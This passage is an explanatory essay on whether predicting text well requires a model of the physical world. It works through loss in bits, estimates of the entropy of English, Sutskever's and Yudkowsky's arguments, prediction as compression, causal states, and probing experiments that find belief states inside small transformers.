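# Whether predicting text well requires a model of the physical world

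## What next-token prediction asks of a model

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. The large ones behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are all first trained on next-token prediction. The program reads a stretch of text, assigns a probability to every possible next piece, or token, and then adjusts its internal numbers so that the token that came next would have received a higher probability. Training repeats this many times. Qwen3 8B, a fairly small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was trained on 36 trillion tokens (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025, *Large language models and the entropy of English*).

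Although next-token prediction is defined only in terms of text, some researchers, including OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, argue that a program cannot predict text well without modelling the reality that people write about. Others reply that text records what people say and believe, and that much of the physical world is never written about. The disagreement is partly about words, because "predicting well" and "modelling the world" can each mean several things. The argument that prediction requires a world model is far stronger for some combinations of these meanings than for others.

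### Scoring a sentence in bits

Language models process and predict text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Common words are usually single tokens, while rarer ones are split into several. OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has 100,278 distinct tokens, and Scheibner and colleagues count an average of 4.79 characters per token on English web pages.

Predicting one token at a time sounds modest, but the predictions together fix a probability for any text of any length. This follows from the chain rule of probability, which Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, gives as the standard description of what these models learn:

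p(x₀, x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₀) × p(x₁ | x₀) × … × p(xₙ | x₀, …, xₙ₋₁)

The upright bar means "given". Each factor is a conditional probability, the probability of one token given everything before it.

To score a prediction, take the probability that the model gave to the token which actually came next, and turn it into bits with the formula −log₂ p. A probability of 1/2 costs one bit, 1/4 costs two, and 1/1,024 costs ten. Here is a short sentence with invented but plausible numbers:

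| Token | Probability given the words before it | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| The | 1/8 | 3 |
| glass | 1/1,024 | 10 |
| fell | 1/32 | 5 |
| and | 1/8 | 3 |
| broke | 1/4 | 2 |
| . | 1/2 | 1 |

The total is 24 bits, or 4 bits per token and 0.96 bits for each of the 25 characters. The average over a large body of text is the cross-entropy loss, and training lowers it.

Most of the loss in this sentence comes from "glass", because a sentence that opens with "The" could be about anything, and knowledge of glassware wouldn't help predict the next word. That knowledge does help predict "broke". A model with no information about what happens to falling glasses might spread its probability over many verbs and give "broke" a probability of 1/64, for a loss of six bits instead of the better model's two. Whatever the better model has learned about glass therefore reduces its total loss on this sentence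 by four bits.

Models cut text into tokens differently, so researchers usually compare them in bits per character or per byte (in plain English text, a character is one byte). This is fair because, as *Byte Language Models* (2026) notes, cutting up a text reversibly doesn't change its total entropy, only the number of tokens it is spread over.

### Why the true probabilities score best

Suppose that after the words "The glass fell off the table and", writers continue with "broke" three times out of four and "bounced" the fourth time. A model that gives "broke" a probability of 0.75 and "bounced" 0.25 has an average loss of 0.81 bits. A vaguer model that gives each word a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 1 bit. An overconfident model that gives "broke" 0.99 has the highest average loss, 1.67 bits, because its loss is more than six bits each time the word is "bounced".

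The general rule, as Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, set it out, splits the loss into two parts:

L(q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

Here p stands for the true conditional probabilities and q for the model's, and both terms are averages over the contexts in which a token can occur. H(p) is the entropy, the unpredictability that remains even for someone who knows the true probabilities, and it is 0.81 bits in the example. KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p/q) and measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, because ln x is at most x − 1, so the average of ln(q/p) under the true probabilities is at most the sum of q minus the sum of p, which is zero. It equals zero only where q and p coincide. The expected loss is therefore lowest when q and p coincide in every context,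 and a predictor that achieves this is optimal.

A calibrated model is not necessarily optimal. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues use the example of a model that ignores the context and always gives each token its overall frequency in the language. It is perfectly calibrated, because tokens it rates at 5% appear 5% of the time, but it is still a terrible predictor. They show that for a calibrated model, the KL term equals the information about the next token that the context contains and the model fails to use. If a model of the physical world improves prediction, it must do so by reducing this term, because the entropy term is the same for every model.

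The "true" probabilities describe what writers put next, which may differ from what glasses do. They also can't be the frequencies in the training data. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) observes that a long enough stretch of text occurs only once in a dataset, so going by the dataset alone, its continuation is certain and the entropy is zero. A program that had simply memorised the data would then count as perfect, and it would need no knowledge of anything. The argument about world models works only if "optimal" means optimal on new text from the same source.

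### How much loss remains in English

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess the next letter of a passage and used their guesses to estimate their uncertainty. It fell as they saw more of the text, up to about 100 letters. Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, give his estimate of the lower limit as 0.6 to 1.0 bits per letter, compared with about 4.8 for random strings of 26 letters and a space. In 1990 Wolfgang Hilberg reanalyzed Shannon's data and argued that the uncertainty keeps falling in inverse proportion to the square root of the text's length, approaching zero as the text grows without limit.

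Language models now do Shannon's prediction task with far more context. A model's loss is an upper bound on the entropy because the KL term is never negative. Scheibner and colleagues ran four models on web pages, and their results at 100 characters of context fell within Shannon's range. The loss kept falling up to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of a plateau. Lufkin and colleagues used books and scientific documents of up to 131,008 tokens. Each doubling of the context still lowered the loss, though on their fitted curves each reduction was only about four-fifths of the one before. The lowest achievable loss therefore depends on how much earlier text is available to the predictor.

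The most recent estimates come from Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, who extrapolated from the losses of existing models. For educational web text with short contexts, they put the floor at 0.593 bits per byte, compared with 0.638 for Kimi-K2-Base, an open model from Moonshot AI. For general web pages collected in August 2026, their central estimate converts to about 0.46 bits per byte, with a range of 0.38 to 0.48. They rightly call the uncertainty about this floor the most important limitation of their results, because nobody has observed the floor and the estimate depends on the choice of curve to extrapolate.

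Entropy also depends on the kind of text. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, measured about 3.7 bits per token on 925 short stories from Reddit, with lower values for children's stories and higher ones for poetry. Whether the entropy per character would fall to zero with unlimited context is still open because, as *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) points out, such estimates converge extremely slowly.

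### Optimal, very good, and as good as today's models

Claims about what prediction requires tend to slide between three standards, and they do not support the same conclusions.

An optimal predictor is a mathematical object that nobody has built for English, but we can prove things about it. For instance, its probabilities must reflect every fact recoverable from the context that changes the odds of the next token, however slightly or rarely. Theorists like it because such proofs are possible, and some study what it must keep track of (its "belief states", the probabilities of the hidden conditions behind the text). But the proof concerns only the outputs, so an impossibly large table with the right probabilities for every possible text would also be optimal.

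A very good predictor has a loss close to the floor, but the loss is an average, so it does not show where the remaining errors are. Suppose that one token in 10,000 depends on how falling objects behave, and that a model's loss on each of those tokens is four bits higher than necessary. This raises its average loss by 0.0004 bits per token. The estimated gap between Kimi-K2-Base and the floor is roughly 500 times as large, so a model could predict the behavior of falling objects very badly and still have an excellent average loss. Scheibner and colleagues found something similar in real models. Three of their four models had almost identical losses beyond 1,000 characters of context but differed considerably below 100 characters, where one would expect predictions to depend mostly on spelling and grammar.

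If predicting text well means predicting it as well as today's models do, the question is about a particular set of programs. Finding out what is inside them takes experiments, because theorems about optimal prediction don't determine it.

### What "models the world" could mean

The other half of the claim is just as loose, since the term "world model" remains ambiguous even among the people who build such models, as Zhu remarks. Zhu adopts a broad definition that covers any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics. That is too broad for the question here, because someone could confirm the claim with one kind of evidence and then assert more than that evidence supports. A single event, such as a woman pushing a glass off a table, makes it easier to ask what a language model would need to represent internally.

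In the weak sense, a language model has a model of the physical world if its internal activity carries information about facts in the world. After the language model processes "She pushed the glass off the table", a researcher can work out from the numbers inside it that glass is brittle, or that the sentence describes a fall. The language model may not use this information.

The middle reading requires the model to have internal states that correspond to the things described and the relations between them, and to use those states to predict. Part of the model's internal activity would represent the position of the glass, and would change from "on the table" to "on the floor" as the model reads the sentence. A researcher can test this by overwriting that part so that it represents the glass as back on the table. The model's prediction for the word after "She picked it up from the" should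 then move from "floor" towards "table". If the prediction doesn't change, the model had the information but didn't use it, and only the weak reading holds.

On the strong reading, the model has learned the laws or mechanisms at work and can apply them to questions that don't appear in its training text. If the table is 80 centimetres high and the glass leaves the edge at two metres per second, it lands about 0.8 metres away on Earth and about 2 metres away on the Moon. A correct answer is weak evidence on its own, because the formula is in every physics textbook. A better test would be an arrangement that no one has described, such as a half-full glass sliding off a tilted tray onto a trampoline. Zhu cautions that a model that predicts plausible sequences has not necessarily learned accurate dynamics, and that ordinary training on text does not guarantee reliable predictions under unfamiliar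 interventions or over long stretches of time.

### Which models count as evidence

Asking a leading chatbot about the glass would reveal little about next-token prediction, whatever the answer. Most current commercial systems have also trained on images, so they may have learned about breakage from pictures of broken glasses. And, as Zhu describes, developers follow the prediction stage with fine-tuning on chosen examples and with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. A system trained on thousands of graded physics problems may handle questions about falling objects very well, but that success can't be attributed to text prediction.

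Bad results are hard to interpret too, because further training can disturb a model's original predictions. Three of the four models that Scheibner and colleagues studied had an average uncertainty that closely matched their average loss when the context was long. The fourth, Qwen3 8B, was systematically more confident than its results justified. Alibaba had trained it further with the help of larger models. This is a reason to avoid relying on such models where possible, although one case does not establish that the further training caused the overconfidence.

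Base models are language models trained only on next-token prediction, which makes them cleaner evidence. Lufkin and colleagues used them for their measurements, reasoning that training lowers essentially the same quantity they wanted to estimate. However, a model labeled a base model may not fit this definition exactly. During the prediction stage of Llama 3.2 1B, Meta also used the probabilities of two larger Llama models as targets, so the model learned partly from other models' predictions and not directly from human text.

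Researchers get the most control by training their own model from scratch on data they have chosen, because they then know exactly what it was trained on and how. Scheibner and colleagues did this with one of their four models, which has 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). The character-level models of Ravanbakhsh and colleagues range from under a million parameters to 170 million. The drawback is that these models are small. If one has no trace of the glass on the floor, a larger model still might.

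## The argument that predicting text requires knowing the world

In March 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, that next-token prediction might let a program match people but never surpass them. Sutskever disagreed, saying that predicting the next token well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He granted that the program learns statistics, but argued that it can't compress them without understanding the features of the world that produce them.

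The reality he went on to describe was mostly people, whose thoughts, feelings and ideas he thought a program could deduce from text well enough to guess how someone wiser than any real person would behave. He put the claim more broadly that month in a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA (edited transcript in Thompson, 2023, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*). He said that text is "a projection of the world", and that a network that predicts it learns about the world, including people's motivations and situations.

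Sutskever's main example of physical knowledge was color. Networks trained only on text rate red as more similar to orange than to blue, although they have never received any light. He argued that visual information leaks slowly into text. A person hears perhaps a billion words in a lifetime and needs eyes to learn about color, but a network trained on trillions of words can learn much of the same information from text alone. The example is suggestive but supports only a modest conclusion. People describe sunsets and autumn leaves as red and orange, so a network could learn the similarities from such phrases without having anything inside it that corresponds to light.

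### The last page of a detective novel

Sutskever used his best-known illustration at least as early as October 2022, in the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *What, if anything, do AIs understand?* In it, a program has processed a mystery novel up to the sentence on the last page where the detective names the criminal, and the next word is the name. A very good predictor would narrow it down to two or three characters, and Sutskever argued that it could not do so without going deep into the meaning of the book.

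A predictor that gives eight suspects equal probability has a loss of three bits on the culprit's name, while one that has narrowed them to two equally likely suspects has a loss of one bit. To remove those two bits of loss by inference from the story, the predictor would have to combine clues about motives and alibis, and often physical facts too, such as how long a poison takes to act or whether a window was too small to climb through.

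But a predictor could also save some of those bits without following the plot, because mystery writers rarely make the most obvious suspect guilty. And in a novel of 100,000 tokens, saving two bits on a single name changes the average loss by only 0.00002 bits per token. Sutskever himself offered the example as an "intuitive argument" and called understanding a nebulous concept, unlike the loss, which is easy to measure.

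Sutskever also had some experimental support. Before the first of OpenAI's GPT language models, researchers there trained a small network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. They found that one of its artificial neurons tracked whether a review was positive or negative. Sutskever told Huang that this validated the idea that good prediction uncovers hidden facts in the data. The network did learn something it wasn't explicitly trained to detect, but this was the reviewer's opinion, which is much more closely tied to the words of a review than the product's condition is.

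### When the writer has the easier job

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, made a related argument about texts that are easier to write than to predict. For example, a web page might list products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. Whoever wrote "8633 = 89 × 97" could pick 89 and 97 and multiply them, but a program reading from left to right reaches 8633 first and has to factor it to predict what follows. This is tedious for small numbers, and no known method on ordinary computers can do it in a reasonable time when the primes are hundreds of digits long.

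Another of his examples is a list of hashes, each followed by the text that produced it. A hash function scrambles a text into a fixed-length string. A good one is quick to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Again, the writer only has to compute the hashes, while the predictor has to reverse them to work out the texts.

Yudkowsky also pointed to the results sections of scientific papers and to news reports. These matter more here because their writers get the answer from the world. Suppose a student drops a steel ball from 20 metres, times the fall, and writes that it took 2.0 seconds. A program predicting "2.0" has no timer, so it must either have encountered a very similar report or work out the answer from the height. For the same reason, Yudkowsky argued, imitating human writers doesn't limit a program to human ability. Predicting human error can also take more ability than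 making the error, because it requires knowledge of the person.

The argument works well against the idea that prediction is mere copying, but it is less useful for working out what a predictor will contain. Yudkowsky conceded that GPT models obviously wouldn't factor large numbers, and critics replied that we can't infer what a model will learn from how demanding its loss function is. Also, even a reader who knows a great deal about the world often can't tell from the opening of a news report what happened next. That uncertainty is part of the entropy of the text, which no predictor can reduce.

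### Prediction as compression

When Sutskever speaks of compressing statistics, he is using the old result that a program that predicts a text well can also store it in less space. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) traces this connection to Shannon's papers of 1948 and 1951. Sutskever told Huang that learning through compression was one of OpenAI's two big ideas at the start. He reasoned that to compress data really well "you must extract all the hidden secrets which exist in it".

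The usual method is arithmetic coding. In the example "The glass fell and broke.", the invented probabilities gave a total loss of 24 bits. The encoder divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible first tokens, giving each a part as wide as its probability. "The" has a probability of 1/8, so the encoder keeps that eighth. It divides the eighth among the possible second tokens, keeps the 1/1,024 of it that belongs to "glass", and repeats this for each token through the full stop. The final interval is 1/2²⁴ wide, and the encoder stores a binary number that identifies it. A decoder with the same language model makes the same divisions and uses the stored number to recover the tokens.

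This takes at most two bits more than the model's loss, as *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) shows. The sentence therefore fits into 26 bits, compared with 200 in ordinary storage at one byte per character. Because a lower loss means a smaller file, *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard way of training language models as training for maximum compression.

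Marcus Hutter, who co-wrote that paper, has long promoted the further idea that compressing well takes intelligence. KurzweilAI's *Hutter Prize for Lossless Compression of Human Knowledge* (2006) reported that in August 2006 he announced a 50,000-euro prize for compressing a 100-megabyte file of Wikipedia text below the record of 18 megabytes. The contest now uses a one-gigabyte file and a nominal 500,000 euros. The Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* gives the current record as about 110 megabytes, or 0.88 bits per byte. The contest's rationale is that Wikipedia captures a large amount of human knowledge, so a program that compresses it better probably has to be smarter.

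The theory behind this comes from Ray Solomonoff, who in 1964 described a predictor that averages the predictions of every possible computer program. Short programs count for more, because a program q with a length of ℓ(q) bits has a weight of 2^−ℓ(q). Delétang and colleagues give the guarantee that follows, where S is the probability that Solomonoff's predictor assigns to a text x:

−log₂ S(x) ≤ −log₂ q(x) + ℓ(q)

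The total loss of Solomonoff's predictor on any text exceeds that of any program q by at most the length of q. Suppose a million-bit program predicts reports of experiments very well because it simulates the physics. Solomonoff's predictor would then lose at most a million bits more than that program, however many reports there were, so the excess per report would shrink towards zero as their number grew. This is probably the best theoretical reason to connect compression with the discovery of laws. But no computer can run Solomonoff's predictor, and the guarantee applies only to that predictor's loss. A language model is a different kind of program, with a fixed size and a particular way of learning.

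Compression alone requires very little knowledge. Gzip, a common program that mostly exploits repeated strings, shrinks the Hutter Prize file to 32.3% of its size, and Delétang and colleagues show how to turn gzip into a predictor of text. Nobody would say gzip has a model of the world. Sutskever's claim therefore has to be about extremely good compression, and the argument depends on how good compression must be before it requires knowledge of the world.

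Delétang and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that DeepMind trained mainly on text. It compressed pieces of photographs to 43.4% of their size and recorded speech to 16.4%. PNG, an image format, reached 58.5% on the photographs, and FLAC, an audio format, reached 30.3% on the speech. Chinchilla may have achieved its results without having learned from text what the world looks or sounds like. Each image sample was a grayscale patch of only 32 by 64 pixels, and neighboring pixels tend to have similar brightness. A model that is good at picking up patterns in what it has just processed could use that similarity without any information about what the photograph showed. Chinchilla's percentages also leave out the size of the model. When the researchers counted the parameters of Llama 2 7B, a Meta model, as part of the compressed file, one gigabyte of Wikipedia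 grew to about 14 gigabytes.

Mazor and colleagues have since made the equivalence between prediction and compression precise by proving that efficient predictors are equivalent, to within two bits, to efficient compressors that keep texts in alphabetical order, as arithmetic coding does. Other compressors can do far better than any efficient predictor if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), as most cryptographers believe they do. This limit on the equivalence bears on Yudkowsky's hashes.

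Suppose each line of a text contains a scrambled version of 100 random bits, followed by the original bits. A one-way function does the scrambling and gives a different 100-bit result for each input. A compressor can store only the original bits, because the decoder can recompute the scrambled ones. But a predictor has to work from left to right, so it loses about 100 bits on the scrambled string, which looks random, and up to 100 more on the original, because it can't reverse the function in any reasonable time. The lowest possible loss may therefore be out of reach for every practical program, even when a short description of the text exists.

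### The four premises

The examples and the theory of compression fit together into one argument with four premises:

1. Text is an effect of the world, acting through writers.
2. So some next tokens depend on facts that the preceding text does not state.
3. A predictor with the lowest possible loss must exploit all of that dependence.
4. Exploiting it takes internal states that represent the facts or mechanisms.

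Premise 1 only requires the world to be one of the causes of text, which is hard to deny. For example, a bottle cracks in a freezer and its owner complains about it online. The connection can be loose, since people also invent things and make mistakes, but the premise allows for that. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objects that mimicking what people say is different from modelling the world, but the premise is not about models. For the same reason, it does not yet support any of the three readings of "models the world".

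Premise 2 is also about text, and the steel ball example shows that it is true. The student's report gives the height of the drop and the predictor has to supply the time, which depends on the strength of gravity whether or not anyone mentions gravity. The premise doesn't specify how common such tokens are or which parts of the physical world they depend on. A perfect predictor of text doesn't need facts that never affect what anyone writes.

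Premise 3 concerns the predictor, and it holds because only the true probabilities give the lowest expected loss. If the text contains evidence about a fact that affects the odds of the next token, the true probabilities change with that evidence, and so must the activity inside the predictor that produces them. This establishes the weak reading, but only for an optimal predictor and for facts that affect the wording.

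Any stronger conclusion needs premise 4. The middle reading holds if exploiting the dependence requires internal states that represent the bottle, the freezer and the relation between them, and the predictor uses those states. The strong reading holds if exploiting the dependence requires the mechanism, for instance that water expands as it freezes and presses on the glass, and the predictor can apply that mechanism to arrangements nobody has written about. The phrase "facts or mechanisms" groups two very different kinds of knowledge, since a predictor could keep track of where everything is in a story without having a general rule about what freezing does.

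Sutskever's later remarks make the strong reading look doubtful for the models of 2025. When Patel interviewed him again that November (*Ilya Sutskever*, 2025), he still described the training text as the whole world "as projected by people onto text", but he also said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He said a fifteen-year-old has learned from a tiny fraction of the data and knows much less, but knows it more deeply and doesn't make the mistakes that models make. He described a model that fixes a bug by introducing a second one, then fixes the second by bringing back the first.

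He compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours, also does well, and will probably have the better career. A program that had learned mechanisms from its training text should be more like the second student, because a mechanism is useful precisely when the program has seen no similar example.

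These remarks don't refute the original argument. Sutskever was talking about finished systems, and he suggested that reinforcement learning might have made them too narrowly focused, so the training that follows next-token prediction may be partly responsible. He also said it is very hard to understand how a model relies on its prediction training. But he had claimed in 2023 that better prediction brings real understanding, and by 2025 he considered poor generalization the most fundamental problem with models that predict text extremely well. Either their predictions were still too far from optimal, or good prediction requires less understanding than he had suggested.

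### A bottle in the freezer

The difference between premises 3 and 4 is easiest to see in numbers. Let w stand for a possible state of the world, such as "the water froze". The probability of the next token is then

P(next | text) = Σ P(w | text) × P(next | w, text)

where the sum runs over all the possible states w. The first factor is how likely each state is, given what the text says. The second is how likely writers are to continue with a particular token if that state holds.

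Suppose the text is "She left a full glass bottle of water in the freezer overnight. By morning it had". The water either froze, with a probability of 0.9, or did not, with a probability of 0.1, perhaps because the freezer was faulty. If it froze, the next word is "cracked" half the time, because the bottle may have survived or the writer may prefer "burst". If it didn't freeze, the word is "cracked" only one time in a hundred. All of these numbers are invented. The right prediction is

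0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.451

A predictor that doesn't account for what freezers do to full bottles might give "cracked" a probability of only 0.05. If we count only whether the next word is "cracked", its average loss is 1.99 bits, compared with 0.99 bits for a predictor with the right probability. By premise 3, an optimal predictor can't have this extra loss of about 1.0 bit on the token.

However, the formula does not determine how a predictor must arrive at 0.451. It is an identity of probability theory and holds for any variable w, even the writer's blood type. A program could estimate the chance that the water froze, estimate how people write about frozen bottles, and combine the two. It could instead have learned from thousands of similar passages that "cracked" often follows when "freezer", "bottle" and "overnight" appear together. If that association also gives 0.451, the program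 gains the same bit without any internal state that represents the water.

Changing the story makes the two programs' predictions differ only temporarily. Suppose the text adds that the power failed soon after she closed the door, and that this lowers the probability of freezing to 0.2. The right prediction falls to 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.01, or 0.108. A program that tracks the water can reach this prediction by revising one number. A program that relies only on the three words stays at 0.451 and loses an extra 0.4 bits on average. But it could correct its prediction by learning another association, between power failures and things that stay unfrozen. It could also learn associations for a bottle that is half empty or contains vodka.

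For any list of stories, however long, some set of associations gives the same probabilities as a model of the water and the glass, and so has the same loss. Someone who accepts premises 1 to 3 can still reject premise 4. Most serious disagreement about world models in language models is about premise 4.

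## What a perfect predictor must keep track of

According to premise 3, a predictor with the lowest possible loss must exploit every way the next token depends on unstated facts, but this leaves open what the predictor must retain as it moves through a text. Nobody can work that out for English. For very simple artificial sources of text, it takes only a few lines of arithmetic, and researchers have checked whether networks trained on such text retain the required information.

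### A source with three hidden states

A hidden Markov model is a mathematical description of a process that emits tokens. At each step the process is in one of several hidden states, and the tokens don't directly show which one. It emits a token and moves to its next state, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example called the Zero-One-Random process. It emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, then repeats, so a typical stretch is 011010010. We can call its three hidden states Zero, One and Random, after what it is about to emit.

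Suppose an observer knows these rules but starts reading at an arbitrary point. Before the first token, each state has a probability of 1/3. The list (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) is the observer's belief state, and each new token changes it.

To calculate the change, the observer needs one matrix, or grid of numbers, for each possible token. The entry in row i and column j of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that a process in state i emits the token x and moves to state j. With the states in the order Zero, One, Random, and semicolons between the rows, the matrices are

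T⁽⁰⁾ = [0, 1, 0; 0, 0, 0; 1/2, 0, 0]

T⁽¹⁾ = [0, 0, 0; 0, 0, 1; 1/2, 0, 0]

If η is the current belief, the belief after the token x is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / sum(ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

The observer multiplies the belief by the matrix for the observed token, then divides the results by their sum so that the new probabilities add up to one. This divisor is also the probability the observer gave that token before seeing it.

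If the first token is 1, the multiplication gives (1/6, 0, 1/3). Dividing by the sum, 1/2, gives the new belief, (1/3, 0, 2/3). The state can't be One, because the process only gets there by emitting a 0. If the second token is 0, the same steps give (1/2, 1/2, 0). The table compares this belief with two others and gives the probabilities of the next token and of the next two tokens.

| Tokens so far | Belief (Zero, One, Random) | Next is 0 | Next two are 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
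|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 10 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 01 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

The next token has even odds in all three rows, but the beliefs and the longer futures differ. If the next token is 0, the one after it must be 1 in the "10" case and 0 in the "01" case. A predictor that retained only the even odds couldn't distinguish these cases, so it would have a loss of one full bit on a token that an optimal predictor predicts with certainty. To minimize its loss on every token, a predictor must therefore retain information that doesn't yet affect its prediction of the next token.

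In this process, three tokens are always enough to identify the state, and the observer can only ever have one of seven beliefs about it. But even in a process this simple, as Shai and colleagues point out, prediction takes more than knowing the rules. A language model can learn the rules once, in training, but it has to work out the current state in each new text.

The theory covers English in principle, even though English is far more complex than the output of a machine that prints bits in threes. Any collection of token sequences can be treated as the output of a hidden Markov model if the model can have infinitely many hidden states. In practice, nobody can write down the matrices for English.

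### The smallest summary that loses nothing

So far the observer has needed a description of the process. James Crutchfield and Karl Young removed this requirement in 1989 by introducing causal states, which are defined only in terms of the tokens. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if every possible future, of any length, has the same probability after one as after the other. In the Zero-One-Random process, all long pasts that end just before the fixed 0 share a causal state, whatever the earlier random bits were.

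Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001) proved in *Computational Mechanics* that the causal state predicts the future as well as the complete past does. They also proved that no equally good summary has lower entropy, which is the average number of bits needed to record it, and that any equally good summary with the same entropy is the causal state under different labels. For the Zero-One-Random process, the entropy is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, once an observer has identified the state. A record of the complete past would grow by one bit for every three tokens.

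Causal states are the smallest summary of the past that predicts the future as well as possible. Suppose another summary lumps together pasts from two causal states. The correct forecasts for those pasts differ, so the summary's forecast is a blend of the two, and it predicts worse because a blend has higher entropy than its parts have on average. A summary that predicts as well as the causal states may divide a causal state into finer pieces but can't mix it with another, so anyone who knows the summary can work out the causal state. Anything that can be worked out from a summary has no more entropy than the summary, so the causal states have no more entropy than any summary that predicts equally well.

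This makes premise 3 exact: the causal state must be recoverable from whatever a perfect predictor retains. Shalizi and Crutchfield write that causal states record "every difference (about the past) that makes a difference (to the future)".

The result applies most directly to a predictor that discards the text and keeps only a summary, as recurrent neural networks do. Almost all current language models are transformers, which can look back at every earlier token in their context. A transformer could therefore recover a distinction from the text when it matters, instead of tracking it throughout. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the implication is much less obvious for transformers and treat it as a hypothesis to test.

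The definition of causal states also determines what a perfect predictor can ignore. Suppose the random bit comes from a coin in some rounds and from a die in others, with even numbers written as 1 and odd numbers as 0. A full description of the process now needs an additional hidden state, but the probabilities of the text are unchanged. The coin rounds and the die rounds therefore share a causal state, and a predictor could not learn to tell them apart from any amount of this text. Infinitely many hidden Markov models can produce the same text in this way. Causal states likewise leave out physical facts that never affect the wording.

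The name "causal state" is somewhat misleading. *Causal blankets* (2020) explains that these states reliably support claims about what would happen if something were different only when the observer sees the entire system. Otherwise they are merely predictive. Suppose a daily log lists barometer readings and rainfall but not air pressure. Rain is more likely when the reading is low, so a perfect predictor of the log must distinguish low readings from high ones. It doesn't need to represent that pushing the needle down with a finger won't bring rain, because nobody in the log does that. A predictor can therefore be optimal for its text and still lack the mechanism, which counts against the strong reading.

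### Belief states inside small networks

Shai and colleagues were the first to look for these belief states inside transformers. They trained small transformers on the output of processes with three to five hidden states and two or three possible tokens. The networks received only the tokens. For every possible input, the researchers used the update rule to calculate the correct belief state, then looked for it in the network's internal activity.

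Their main process, Mess3, has three hidden states and emits the tokens A, B and C. Unlike Zero-One-Random, it leads an observer through infinitely many different beliefs about which state it is in. Each belief consists of three probabilities that add up to one, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. The points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

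The network's activity after each token was a list of 64 numbers. The researchers used linear regression to find the weighted sums of those numbers that came closest to the three correct probabilities. A simple predictor like this, which estimates a property from a model's internal activity, is called a probe. When they plotted the probe's output in the triangle, the points closely reproduced the fractal.

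With 64 numbers to combine, a regression might find a pattern that isn't there. As a control, the researchers shuffled the correct beliefs among the inputs and ran the regression again. The fractal disappeared, and every point was near the center of the triangle. In another check, they fitted the probe on 20% of the inputs and still found the fractal in the other 80%. The fractal also emerged gradually during training and became more accurate as the loss fell.

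Even so, Mess3 can't show whether the network represents beliefs or only its next prediction. Each belief in this process has its own next-token probabilities, and a linear formula converts one into the other. A network that represented only its next prediction would therefore produce the same picture.

For that reason the second process, Random-Random-XOR (RRXOR), is more informative. It emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many with identical next-token probabilities. The researchers compared the distances between belief states with the distances between the corresponding points in the network's activity. The R² was 0.95, where 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 no linear relationship. When they used distances between next-token probabilities instead, it was 0.31. The network had evidently kept distinctions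 that it didn't need for its next prediction, as the theory implies an optimal predictor would.

The researchers found the whole pattern of these beliefs only when they combined the activity of all the network's layers, its successive stages of processing. It makes sense that the last layer alone wasn't enough, since it only has to produce the next prediction and can drop other information.

Later work by the same group showed that the beliefs a network represents need not be about hidden states in the ordinary sense. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older recurrent design, on a process that no hidden Markov model with a finite number of states can generate. The tokens are ordinary symbols, but the most compact description of the process uses the mathematics of a single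 quantum bit and represents each belief as a point in a disc. The researchers found this disc in the activity of both networks. The similarities between pairs of beliefs matched the disc with an R² of at least 0.99, compared with at most 0.56 for an approximation based on the last three tokens. The networks had learned the most compact summary for prediction, and such a summary doesn't have to resemble the mechanism that produced the data.

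The physical world consists of many separate things, and a single joint belief about all of them quickly grows large. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined the outputs of five independent processes into a single token with 432 possible values and no visible sign that it had five parts. A joint belief about the processes varies in 242 dimensions, but five separate beliefs need only two each, or ten altogether. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's activity, so it had apparently separated the five processes.

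The researchers then replaced some of the tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell which tokens are genuine, so the beliefs about the five processes come to depend on one another, and tracking them separately makes predictions worse. The networks still used about ten dimensions early in training. When the noise was heavy, they later added dimensions and recovered the lost accuracy.

This preference for separate parts gives some support to the middle reading, which requires internal states that correspond to particular things. But each belief in the experiment matched one to one with a prediction of its own process's next output, so, as with Mess3, the networks may have represented only five separate predictions.

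### Closer to real language models

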